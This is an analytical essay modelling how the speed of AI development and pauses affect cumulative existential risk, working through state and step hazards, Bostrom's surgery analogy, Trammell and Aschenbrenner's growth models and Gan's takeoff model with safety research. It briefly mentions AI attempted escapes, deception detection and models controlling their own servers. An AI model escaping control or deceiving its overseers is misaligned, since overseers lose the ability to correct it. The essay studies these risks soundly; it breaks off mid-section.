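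McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. He called both guesses very uncertain. The 50 percent is between Ord's estimate of 10 percent for this century, which assumes serious efforts to reduce the risk, and the 90 percent or more that McAleese thought possible with no safety work.

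For state risks, McAleese used Ord's estimates per century, which are about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Together these total about 0.003 percent a year, roughly 1/300 of the gain from a year of research. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other risks, humanity could put off superintelligence for a thousand years. Over that time they would add up to about 3 percent.

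His break-even point should be about 2 percent of background risk a year, which makes the case for delay stronger than he suggested when he wrote that humanity should hurry if each extra year without superintelligence adds more than about 1 percent. At a 50 percent AI risk, one year of research raises the chance of a safe transition from 50 to 51 percent, a relative gain of 2 percent. A background catastrophe matters only if the transition would otherwise have gone well, so its probability would have to reach about 2 percent a year to cancel the gain.

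The main reason to hurry was the risk from other dangerous technologies, which superintelligence might prevent if it came first and went well. McAleese combined Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other or unforeseen human-made risks into about 8 percent for the century, and classed them all as step risks. By his numbers, a delay that made humanity face all of these steps before superintelligence would have to last 4.6 years to offset the risk it added, but a delay that ended just before the steps began would add none of this risk.

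Calling them step risks is questionable, because once many people can make a dangerous pathogen, the danger lasts as long as they have that ability. McAleese himself warned that the state risk might be very high if anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Treated as a constant state risk, the 8 percent is about 0.09 percent a year, still far below the gain from research. The classification therefore matters most for short delays near the arrival of a new technology.

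Kenzi Amodei raises a deeper objection, reported in the reading-group guide, to Bostrom's judgment that state risks before AI are low. There are about 10²² observable stars and no visible sign of alien civilizations, so some stage between a lifeless planet and a civilization spread across space must be very hard to pass. A runaway AI would probably spread visibly too, so the obstacle is unlikely to be AI. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it may be some danger that comes before AI, and waiting would then be riskier than Ord's figures imply. The argument is weak if the hard stage was the origin of life, which humanity has already passed. AI could also still be the obstacle, because it could destroy its makers without expanding into space.

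### A step that ends a state risk

Some steps are worth taking because they end a continuing danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. Someone with an aneurysm faces the same kind of choice, but the heart patient is likely to die within months without the operation.

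The fatal condition in this comparison is the mortality of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 years by keeping death rates at those of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

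(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The limit is much lower if the medical benefits are modest. By the same formula, a rise from 40 to 60 years would justify a risk of up to 33 percent.

The conclusion doesn't carry over directly to existential risk. An average of 40 remaining years of life corresponds to a hazard of about 2.5 percent a year, roughly 800 times the state risk to humanity in McAleese's calculation. At McAleese's rate, state risk would take about 3,300 years to match a single 10 percent step risk, or about 115 years if the 8 percent risk from new technologies is counted as recurring every century. Bostrom deliberately takes the standpoint of existing people. He notes that existential risk becomes central once future generations count, and that from their standpoint even very long delays can be best if they make the transition safer.

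Sandberg's general rule for survival is that a risky transition that lowers state risk should happen early, unless going early makes it riskier. A transition that leaves state risks unchanged can wait indefinitely. A patient may also do better to wait for a more skillful surgeon, and Bostrom's paper models how long to wait.

The surgical comparison also assumes that the operation cures the disease. Building the first nuclear weapons was a step that created a lasting danger of nuclear war. If superintelligence also created a lasting danger, the gain from moving to it would be smaller.

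### From one launch to many levels

McAleese's model has one launch and one jump in risk. He judged that the AI systems of 2022 posed no significant existential risk. Bostrom concedes that launch may happen through a gradual process of advances and deployments rather than at a single moment, but he expects the main trade-offs to still apply.

Bostrom's review of earlier work describes other models that divide the risk differently. Binder (2021) weighs a steady background risk against a one-off transition risk and finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard rate. Jones (2024) instead assumes a constant annual extinction risk from AI and asks how long society should run AI for the sake of economic growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner tie part of the hazard to the level of technology, so faster progress can reduce total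 risk by shortening the time spent at each level.

These choices lead to different advice about when to stop. If AI carries a constant annual risk, as in Jones's model, shutting it down after ten years avoids all of the eleventh year's risk. In Binder's model, a society that has survived the transition gains no safety from shutting the AI down.

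## Measuring hazard by capability or by calendar date

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Jones's constant annual risk as a constant risk for each proportional increase in technology, such as each doubling. The two descriptions give the same numbers while technology grows at a steady rate, because every year then contains the same number of doublings. If AI development slowed to half speed, however, the annual risk would stay the same if risk were fixed per year but would halve if it were fixed per doubling.

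To estimate how a change in the pace of AI progress affects total risk, a forecaster therefore has to decide whether the hazard depends on the date, the level of capability that AI systems have reached, or each gain in capability. The cumulative hazard H has so far been a sum over months. Rewriting it as a sum over capability levels shows where the speed of progress matters.

### From months to levels of capability

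Let F be a capability index, a number that orders AI systems by ability. Gan sets F to 0 at Automated Coder and to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Let v be the speed of progress, the amount F rises per month.

The state hazard h(F) is the chance of catastrophe per month while the most capable system stands at F. The step hazard k(F) is the chance per unit of capability gained. Developers gain v units in a month, so the step hazard adds k(F) × v to the monthly hazard:

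λ = h(F) + k(F) × v

Now divide the climb from 0 to 1 into thin slices, each ΔF wide. Crossing a slice takes ΔF/v months. Multiplying the monthly hazard by this time gives the slice's contribution to H:

(h + k × v) × ΔF/v = h × ΔF/v + k × ΔF

The speed cancels out of the step term, because faster progress brings more step hazard per month but for proportionally fewer months. Adding up the slices, and letting them shrink, gives

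H = ∫ h(F)/v(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where both integrals run over the whole climb and v(F) is the speed of progress when capability stands at F. For a single stage these are the λT and s of the earlier formula, H = s + λT.

Suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a month and the step hazard is 0.15 for the whole climb. If the climb takes 10 months, H is 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 and the cumulative risk is 22.1 percent. At twice the speed, H falls to 0.20 and the risk to 18.1 percent. At half the speed, H rises to 0.35 and the risk to 29.5 percent. However fast the developers go, the risk can't fall below the 13.9 percent that comes from the steps.

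The formula requires capability to rise continuously, so that AI development passes each level once. During a complete pause v is zero, so one has to add the length of the pause multiplied by the state hazard at that level. If a war or an economic collapse set technology back, humanity would face the risks of some levels twice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again.

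### Acceleration when only the level matters

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone, so k is zero. When they write that acceleration lowers "cumulative risk", they mean that it lowers H. With only the state term, any increase in v at any level reduces H, whatever the shape of h, as long as H is already finite.

This holds even when acceleration visibly makes the world more dangerous. If the hazard is 0.5 percent a month for 12 months and then 5 percent a month for 6 months, H is 0.06 + 0.30 = 0.36 and the cumulative risk is 30.2 percent. If progress runs at twice the speed, the hazard jumps tenfold in month 7 instead of month 13, and people living through month 7 would have good reason to blame the acceleration. But the two stages together take only 9 months, so H is 0.18 and the risk is 16.5 percent. In slides for a 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise this possibility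 with the phrase "Illusion of risky growth?"

Moving through the dangerous levels faster lowers total risk only if the hazard is lower afterward. The calculation stops when AI reaches the end of those levels, in month 9 on the faster path and month 18 on the slower one, and leaves out any hazard that remains. If the hazard stayed at 5 percent a month, the faster path would have a cumulative hazard H of 0.63 by month 18 and a risk of 46.7 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for the slower path.

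Long-run survival here requires H to be finite over all future time, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition. If H is infinite, a temporary acceleration can change the date of the catastrophe but can't prevent it. The two acknowledge that in that case acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model of this kind, in which the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption and nobody acts to reduce it. When consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by a fixed amount each year, and faster growth makes that amount larger.

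Unlike a temporary acceleration, a permanent one can turn an infinite H into a finite one. Suppose the hazard is 1 divided by the level of technology. If technology grows in a straight line, from 1 to 2 to 3, H is infinite and humanity has no chance of surviving forever. If technology grows as the square, from 1 to 4 to 9, H is 1 and that chance is 37 percent. Permanent stagnation makes H infinite because the hazard stays constant.

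Realistic accelerations may have only a small effect on survival. In one numerical example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard at 0.1 percent a year and let technology leap forward by 10 years. Skipping that decade's hazard lowers cumulative hazard, H, by about 0.011 and raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent.

### When faster experiments are riskier

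The step term in the formula assumes that an experiment is equally dangerous whether it runs alone or alongside others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption by making the step hazard per month proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). A slice of capability then contributes k × v^(ζ−1) × ΔF to H. When ζ is 1, the speed cancels as before. When ζ is below 1, simultaneous experiments are safer than consecutive ones, so acceleration lowers step risk. When ζ is above 1, doubling the pace of experimentation more than doubles the monthly hazard, so acceleration raises step risk.

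AI developers could plausibly be in the convex case, though nobody has measured ζ for AI. A safety team that checks one training run a month may manage two by working harder, but eight would overwhelm it. Incidents in several systems at once are also harder to contain than the same incidents spread over a year.

A one-year pause does not change step risk for any ζ if developers then resume at their old speed, because they still cross every level as fast as they would have without it. Slowing to half speed reduces step risk if ζ is above 1 and increases it if ζ is below 1.

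The December 2025 version of the paper combines state risk and convex step risk. In its abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that earlier work assumes stagnation is perfectly safe. If risky technology already exists, development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for more safety. They conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, quotes a passage explaining that convex step risk can make the risk-minimizing growth rate finite, but that the rate remains positive as long as there is any state risk.

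A hypothetical example shows why there is a best speed. Suppose that at today's pace a climb takes 20 months, the state hazard is 1 percent a month, the step hazard adds 0.05 over the whole climb, and ζ is 2. Doubling the speed halves the state part of H, from 0.20 to 0.10, and doubles the step part, from 0.05 to 0.10.

| Speed, relative to today | State part of H | Step part of H | Total H | Cumulative risk |
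|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 34.6% |
| Same | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 22.1% |
| Double | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.1% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 22.1% |
| Eight times | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 34.6% |

Going slightly faster lowers H if the monthly state hazard is larger than (ζ − 1) times the monthly step hazard. In the example, the state hazard is 1 percent a month and the step hazard is 0.25 percent at today's speed, so going slightly faster lowers H. At double speed both are 1 percent, and going faster no longer lowers H.

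Under the theorem, the best speed is always positive, but it could still be far below today's. If the state part of H were 0.002 and the step part 0.20, again with ζ at 2, the safest speed would be a tenth of today's. Slowing down that much would cut the risk of the climb from 18.3 to 3.9 percent, although 2PM infers from the paper that slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. To set a speed, a regulator needs to know how the hazard divides between state and step, which can't be derived from the theorem.

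Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a government that responds to danger by giving up consumption to buy safety. In the December 2024 version, once the government is already making such sacrifices, the value of ζ above which a brief acceleration raises risk goes up from 1 to

1 + β/(γ − 1)

Here β measures how strongly the hazard falls when society gives up consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a simulation of state risk with β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the threshold is 5. Faster progress raises the immediate danger, but the government responds with stricter measures that more than make up for the added speed.

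This result holds only if one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, which costs the same however many laboratories are at work. They warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit of safety equipment inside each laboratory, which costs more as laboratories are added. In AI, a method for detecting deception may work on many models once someone has found it, but reviewing a model's behavior before release takes people and time for each model.

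There is also no world government. Carl Shulman made this criticism of Aschenbrenner's earlier model, which also assumed a single planner weighing consumption against danger for everyone. He pointed out that such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear war and have no nuclear arsenals. Competing countries accept risks that fall mostly on others, so the threshold for AI is probably closer to 1 than to 5.

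### The objection that halting growth should lower the hazard

Aschenbrenner shared the earlier model on the EA Forum as leopold (2019), in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. A reader, riceissa, doubted its treatment of speed. If growth stopped for 1,000 years, the model would keep the hazard constant, but riceissa expected it to fall sharply because nobody would be inventing dangerous technologies. If all the growth instead happened in an instant, the model implied that humanity would almost certainly survive, but riceissa expected a lot of risk in that short time. Compressing growth should make the hazard curve taller as well as narrower, leaving the area under it about the same.

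Riceissa compared the problem to choosing whether to walk or run through rain, and asked what would change if the raindrops hung motionless in the air. In falling rain, the water landing on a person's head depends on time spent outside, as state risk does. In motionless rain, a person gets wet only by moving into drops, so the total depends on distance covered, as step risk does when ζ is 1. Real rain wets people in both ways, so running reduces the total but doesn't eliminate it.

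Trammell replied in 2020 that the hazard depends partly on "experiments that might go wrong" and that the model was a simplification. But he thought most of the present hazard came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. He guessed that if the hazard at that time was 1 percent a century, halting growth would lower it to perhaps 0.8 percent.

Riceissa had suggested a much larger effect. Ord's estimates of human-made risks add up to about 19 percent for this century, and riceissa thought a halt in growth might cut this to between 0.3 and 4 percent. Trammell answered that Ord's figure did not measure the current hazard, because most of it came from technologies that Ord expected later in the century.

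Both claims can be true. When growth halts, the step hazard disappears at once, which Trammell guesses would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk per century. A halt also keeps society from reaching more dangerous levels, which would account for most of riceissa's reduction. The state-only model already includes this second benefit, since a world that stays at a low level keeps that level's low hazard.

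The remaining disagreement is about the time horizon. At 0.8 percent a century, a halted world would take about 2,800 years to accumulate the same risk as a one-time 20 percent danger. If growth would lead to a nearly safe world after one dangerous century, halting it loses more lives than it saves, but only after a very long time. On these numbers, anyone who cares mainly about the next few centuries has a strong case for halting growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a different conclusion because they count the whole future.

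Much of riceissa's objection holds in the later paper's treatment of transition risk. If step risk is the only risk, complete stagnation is the safest path, because society never attempts the advanced experiments. But if society slows down without stopping, every experiment still happens. When ζ is 1, the delay does not reduce cumulative risk, which is riceissa's case of a hazard curve that grows taller as it narrows.

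The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises a related worry, that the argument for speed may fail if the peak of the hazard is still ahead and very high. That could be the case with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work. A high peak alone doesn't reverse the result for state risk, because halving the time spent at 50 percent a month halves H, just as it does at 5 percent. But a high peak makes other assumptions matter more. If much of the peak is step risk, speed won't reduce it, and if governments can use the time before the peak to prepare, arriving early gives them less of it. The post suggests moving resources into safety without changing the growth rate. This would flatten the curve and is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument.

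### A pause under three assumptions

The earlier example, with 12 months at 0.5 percent a month and then 6 months at 5 percent, shows how much the risk depends on whether the hazard follows capability or the calendar date. Without a pause, H is 0.36 and the cumulative risk is 30.2 percent. Suppose developers consider a 12-month pause, starting either early, in month 6 of the first stage, or late, at month 15, halfway through the second. During the pause nobody trains stronger models, but people keep using existing ones. Development then resumes at its old speed and finishes in month 30.

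If the hazard depends on the level of capability, an early pause adds 12 months at a hazard of 0.5 percent per month, which raises the cumulative hazard H to 0.42 and the total risk to 34.3 percent. A late pause adds 12 months at 5 percent per month, which raises H to 0.96 and the total risk to 61.7 percent.

If the hazard depends on capability steps, the pause adds no risk, because developers still take the same steps. The cumulative risk over all the steps is 30.2 percent with either pause.

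If the hazard depends on the date, it is 0.5 percent a month until month 12 and 5 percent a month from month 12 to month 18, whatever developers do. The risk up to month 18 is therefore 30.2 percent with or without a pause. With a pause, however, AI development continues for another 12 months after month 18, so the total risk also depends on the hazard in those months. If it stays at 5 percent a month, the total risk is 61.7 percent.

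| Hazard depends on | Early pause, risk by month 18 | Early pause, whole climb | Late pause, risk by month 18 | Late pause, whole climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 8.6% | 34.3% | 30.2% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 3.0% | 30.2% | 18.9% | 30.2% |
| Date | 30.2% | 61.7% if the hazard stays at 5% a month | 30.2% | 61.7% if the hazard stays at 5% a month |

By month 18, the early pause has cut the cumulative risk from 30.2 percent to 8.6 percent if the hazard depends on level, or to 3.0 percent if it depends on steps. Much of that reduction is postponement, because the dangerous stage is still to come. Measured over the whole climb, the same pause is useless or slightly harmful. Anyone reporting on a pause therefore has to specify whether they are measuring risk up to a date or up to a capability milestone.

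Comparing both paths at month 30 is fairer, but it requires an estimate of the hazard after the climb. Without a pause, the world spends months 18 to 30 at the final level. If the hazard depends on level, a pause replaces those 12 months with 12 months at the level where the pause happens. The early pause therefore lowers the risk up to month 30 if the hazard at the final level exceeds 0.5 percent a month, while the late pause lowers it only if that hazard exceeds 5 percent a month. People who expect superintelligent AI to remain dangerous for years after its creation should favor an early pause on these grounds, even if the pause produces no safety research.

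The real hazard probably depends on both level and steps. If each accounts for half of the hazard at every point, the early pause raises the risk of the whole climb from 30.2 to 32.3 percent, and the late pause raises it to 48.3 percent. The timing of a pause matters more than the exact split, because an early pause adds little risk under any mixture. These figures exclude any benefit from safety research during the pause, which is usually the reason for proposing one.

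### Dangers that depend on the date

Some causes of danger, most clearly the progress of rivals, keep changing while a company's own models stay the same. Gan cites estimates by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading frontier halted. If the leader paused alone for two years, the capability of the world's best system would stay the same for about a year, after which the rival could advance it further. The hazard facing the leader in the second year would therefore depend on the date, even though its own models had not changed.

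Competition also affects how carefully each company takes its steps. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that the risk depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as technical considerations, because all of these influence how developers trade speed against safety. Two companies training equally capable models could therefore face different step hazards. A new competitor or a chip shortage can also change the hazard on a particular date, even if capability stays the same.

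Security risk also depends partly on the date. A company that has stopped training still has to protect its existing models from theft, and attackers can keep trying and can buy better tools each year. The company may also need a fixed number of months to build a secure data center or vet its staff. If AI improves faster than expected, its models reach a dangerous level of capability before that work is finished.

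Laws and treaties also take time, and more capable AI may not shorten that time much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous for this reason. The hazard is the level of technology, A, multiplied by a policy factor that falls with the date as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard H is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 13.5 percent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, technology grows too fast for the policy factor to keep H finite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

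They present this as one extreme. At the other extreme, governments tighten policy in response to technology, and acceleration lowers risk. The disagreement over the pace of AI is partly about which extreme is closer to reality. Faster AI might frighten governments into acting sooner, but someone who thinks a treaty takes five years to negotiate, whatever the models can do, has a reason to want slower progress. In the two-stage example, suppose an early 12-month pause let governments finish measures that halved the hazard of the second stage. H would be 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.27, and the total risk across both stages would be 23.7 percent, below the 30.2 percent without a pause.

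Chips also accumulate with calendar time, which changes how fast development resumes after a pause. In Gan's scenario, a lab's computing power quadruples every year, and quadrupling the power devoted to research doubles its speed. If the lab in the example pauses in month 6 and restarts a year later with its usual share of computing power, it finishes the remaining 12 months of work in about 7. If the hazard depends only on capability level, the total risk from start to finish is about 25.5 percent, compared with 30.2 percent without a pause and 34.3 percent if the lab resumes at its old speed.

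That is a strange argument for pausing, since the benefit comes from rushing through the dangerous stage afterwards. The benefit disappears if faster experiments are much riskier, and a regulator who wants a gradual restart would have to limit the lab's research computing. In Gan's model, a lab does this after a one-year delay by restarting the original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half.

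### Choosing a scale for capability

Capability has no natural unit, and the same development can look increasingly dangerous on one scale and decreasingly dangerous on another. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. On Epoch's 2026 figures, the score of the best available system rose by about 14 to 15 points a year. Another scale is task length, the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that an AI system can complete reliably.

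Suppose that over one year the index rises 15 points and task length doubles every four months, from 1 hour to 8 hours. Suppose also that the year's steps add 0.30 to H, spread evenly over the months.

| | Months 1–4 | Months 5–8 | Months 9–12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step contribution to H | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gain in index points | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Hazard per index point | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | |
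| Gain in task length | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Hazard per added hour | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.025 | |

The hazard per step stays constant over the year if steps are measured in index points, but falls by a factor of four if they are measured in hours of task length. The AI systems are the same under both measures, and so is the total hazard of 0.30. A scale that divides the same progress into twice as many units has half the hazard per unit. A claim that "each advance is more dangerous than the last" therefore means little unless the speaker says how large an advance is.

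Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point with their own formula, in which step hazard is A^α × (speed of progress)^ζ. If each new technology adds a fixed amount to A, later technologies are more dangerous when α is above zero. If each multiplies A by a fixed factor, later ones are more dangerous when α + ζ is above zero. With α at −1 and ζ at 1, every doubling of A is equally risky, while each added unit is less risky than the one before.

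State hazard avoids part of this problem because it is a rate per month. A system that carries a 1 percent hazard per month does so whether its capability is scored as 150 points on one scale or 8 hours on another. The choice of scale also doesn't change the time spent at that level.

The midpoint of a development path depends on the scale used to measure capability. In Gan's takeoff scenario, it falls at month 15.1 of 18. On a scale that gave more room to early progress, it would come sooner and less of H would precede it. Splitting the path at a described ability, such as Automated Coder, avoids this problem because the choice of scale doesn't change when that ability is reached.

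A scale also has to measure whatever causes the danger. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a forum post on Aschenbrenner's earlier model, asks whether risk depends on knowing how to make a technology or on making it. A civilization could safely know how to build nuclear weapons or advanced AI if it never built them. But some technologies may be dangerous as soon as someone discovers them, and then the number of copies hardly matters.

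The best model an AI company has trained may differ from the models people are using. The Epoch index and task length measure the ability of individual systems, so neither changes when a company goes from running a thousand copies to running a million, or gives a model control of its own servers. If danger grows with the number of copies or with their access, the state hazard rises while both measures stay the same. A forecaster can account for this by letting the hazard h depend on deployment as well as on capability F, but this requires data that companies often keep private.

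### When each way of measuring misleads

A hazard tied to the date is easy to use and adequate while progress keeps a steady pace, but it fails when the pace changes. Suppose a forecaster predicts a hazard of 0.5 percent a month for the next year and 5 percent a month for the six months after that, and AI then develops twice as fast as expected. The forecast implies a cumulative risk of 4.4 percent by month 9, but if the hazard depends on capability level, the risk is 16.5 percent. This is a serious weakness for forecasts of AI, because automated research could change the pace just as the systems become dangerous.

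A hazard tied to capability handles a change of pace better than one tied to calendar date, but it can give false reassurance during a pause. Capability scores stop rising, so an analyst who watches only the scores will conclude that the hazard is constant, even while a rival catches up or thieves copy the models. A hazard tied only to steps up in capability is worse, since it implies that there is no risk during a pause.

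Counting lesser incidents during a pause could help separate step risk from state risk, as suggested earlier, and could also reveal a danger tied to the calendar date. If attempted escapes and serious misuse keep rising with no new models or wider deployment, something else is changing over time, such as attackers' skill or users' familiarity with the systems. The test assumes that the causes of small incidents also cause large ones.

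## How slowing down changes total risk when safety research accumulates

A company that stops training stronger models can keep studying the ones it already has. If what it learns also makes later systems safer, a system that arrives a year late is less dangerous than it would have been on time. The hazard then depends on both the system's capability and the date, because the date affects how much developers have learned about controlling it.

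Gan's model of the takeoff period combines the two. A lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects every later system.

### The hazard formula, term by term

The monthly hazard in the model is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

The square brackets contain the state and step hazard from the earlier formula, as they would be without any safety research. S now stands for safety knowledge rather than the probability of survival, and the factor e^(−S) lowers the hazard as S grows.

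Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by how much it reduces hazard, so every increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. S starts at zero when the Automated Coder arrives and grows by σ each month. At the lab's usual spending on safety, σ is 0.086, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. In the basic model, this knowledge never goes out of date, and it lowers state and step hazard in the same proportion.

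Giving more computing power to safety research speeds up learning less than proportionally. The lab usually gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and 50 percent to capability research. Gan assumes that half of the lab's learning needs no dedicated computing power, since engineers also learn from models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Moving all the computing power from capability research to safety research therefore multiplies the safety share by 11 but the rate of learning by only 2.16. If the lab uses all its computing power to serve customers, learning continues at half speed.

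In a companion paper on competition between labs, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, writes the cumulative hazard as a sum over levels of capability:

H = ∫ [h(F)/v(F) + k(F)] × e^(−σ × t(F)) dF

Here t(F) is the date on which development reaches level F. Without the last factor, speed cancels out of the step term, so delay does not change step risk. Including that factor means delay lowers step risk, because developers know more by the time they attempt each advance. Delay has opposing effects on state risk, since developers know more at each level but spend longer there.

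The second effect can outweigh the first, so that slowing down raises total risk. Suppose that every system has the same state hazard, 2 percent a month before any safety research, and that steps carry no risk. The hazard then depends only on the date, and a longer takeoff adds months of exposure at the end. At Gan's rate of learning, total risk would be 16.7 percent for an 18-month takeoff and 19.3 percent for a 30-month takeoff. Slowing down reduces total risk only if later systems are dangerous enough that the extra safety research done before they arrive lowers risk by more than the extra months add.

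### A year's pause at the start of takeoff

Gan's full-speed scenario carries a 75 percent risk over 18 months. Later systems are far more dangerous than early ones, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard H comes in the last three months. Safety knowledge S reaches 1.55 by the end, and without it the final hazard would be about 5.6 a month instead of 1.20.

Suppose the lab stops capability research for 12 months at the start, when its best system is an Automated Coder, and keeps its usual safety spending. Step hazard disappears during the pause. State hazard begins at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, so the pause adds only 0.018 to H.

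Over the same 12 months, S grows by 1.03, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or 0.356. H for the takeoff that follows drops from 1.386 to 0.493. Adding the 0.018 from the pause itself gives 0.511, a total risk of 40 percent. The pause prevents about fifty times as much cumulative hazard as it adds, because the lab waits while its systems are weakest and nearly all the danger lies ahead.

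Learning also changes the result for the earlier two-stage example, in which the hazard is 0.5 percent a month for 12 months and then 5 percent a month for 6 months. If the hazard depends on capability level, a 12-month pause in month 6 without learning raises total risk from 30.2 to 34.3 percent. If safety knowledge grows at Gan's rate during the pause, total risk falls to 16.9 percent. Even with this learning, a pause in month 15 raises total risk to 47.1 percent, because the lab spends a year with a dangerous system when only three months of development remain.

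### How much depends on the inputs

Gan took both the 75 percent and the 40 percent from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, then set the scale of the hazard so that full speed would give 75 percent, and σ so that the pause would give 40 percent. The calculation is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk. Gan also assumed the steep rise in hazard and the even split between state and step hazard.

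The AI Futures Project originally gave the 40 percent figure for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, not for a pause. Gan represented the regime as a 12-month pause with the lab's stock of chips frozen, and acknowledges that this is a modeling assumption.

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, as Gan also points out. The paper is a preprint by a single economist, who used AI software to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and who reports having checked all of the output. Its most useful contribution is to show how the quantities depend on each other. One can hold the full-speed risk at 75 percent, for instance, and ask what the same pause would achieve if research taught less:

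| Rate of learning | Later hazard multiplied by | Total risk after a 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's rate | 0.356 | 40% |
| Half | 0.596 | 57% |
| A quarter | 0.772 | 67% |
| None | 1 | 76% |

The bottom row assumes that the lab's stock of chips stops growing during the pause. If the stock keeps growing and learning is zero, the risk falls to about 70 percent, because the lab resumes with more computing power and spends less time at the dangerous levels. This assumes that faster experiments are not disproportionately dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the benefit disappears for pauses that start after month 12.8.

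Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming that the pause removes the same proportion of H as before, about 63 percent. The risks then fall to 10, 3.8 and 1.9 percent. A reader who finds 75 percent far too high can still accept the argument for an early pause, although the pause would remove about 3 percentage points of risk if the full-speed risk is 5 percent, compared with 35 if it is 75 percent.

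In another rerun, the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed. That is slow compared with the AI Futures Project's published forecasts, in which, according to Gan, the median ranges from 9 to 18 months, though the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Gan kept the 75 and 40 percent figures and recalculated σ, which came out almost the same, at 0.084. The rerun therefore can't test the size of the benefit, only which policies do better than others. All but one of those comparisons came out the same way.

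The model becomes much less plausible over long periods. In the companion paper, Gan calculates that if three competing labs agreed on the research spending that served their joint interest, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 percent. Learning at 0.086 a month for 69 months reduces the hazard by a factor of about 380. Safety research would have to keep reducing the hazard at the same proportional rate in its sixth year as in its first, with no dead ends and no problems that appear only in stronger systems.

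### Pausing early or late

A pause has a cost and a benefit, and both change as AI systems improve. Let w be the hazard of standing still, meaning the monthly state hazard of the current system, and let R be the cumulative hazard still ahead. If the lab pauses for δ months, the hazard starts at w and falls as knowledge grows, which adds w × (1 − e^(−σδ))/σ to H. After the pause, every remaining hazard is lower by the factor e^(−σδ), which saves R × (1 − e^(−σδ)). Subtracting one from the other gives the net saving:

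(σR − w) × (1 − e^(−σδ))/σ

If the lab resumes exactly the path it left, the pause lowers total risk when σR is larger than w, where R is the remaining cumulative hazard H and w is the monthly hazard of standing still (Gan's timing condition). With σ at 0.086, R has to be more than about 11.6 times w.

The table applies this formula to a 12-month pause at different points in the full-speed scenario. The lab keeps its usual safety spending throughout.

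| Pause starts in month | Hazard of standing still, per month | Cumulative hazard ahead | Net change in H | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 1.39 | −0.88 | 40% |
| 12 | 0.018 | 1.23 | −0.66 | 52% |
| 15.1 | 0.053 | 1.04 | −0.27 | 67% |
| 17 | 0.183 | 0.66 | +0.94 | 90% |

In month 17, one month before the end, the hazard of standing still is about ten times as high as in month 12, and less than half of the original cumulative hazard is left for new knowledge to reduce. Standing still changes from helpful to harmful at month 15.9. This change comes at month 16.7 if the lab moves its capability research computing power into safety, and at month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers, including the part it usually uses for safety.

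Pausing later might still be better, because stronger AI systems may make safety research more productive and knowledge gained from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. Gan allows for both possibilities and finds that a later pause beats an earlier one only if the extra protection it gives afterwards outweighs the protection the earlier pause would have given in the meantime plus the extra hazard of pausing with a stronger system.

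Gan then calculated the best starting date for a 12-month pause in which the research computing power goes to safety:

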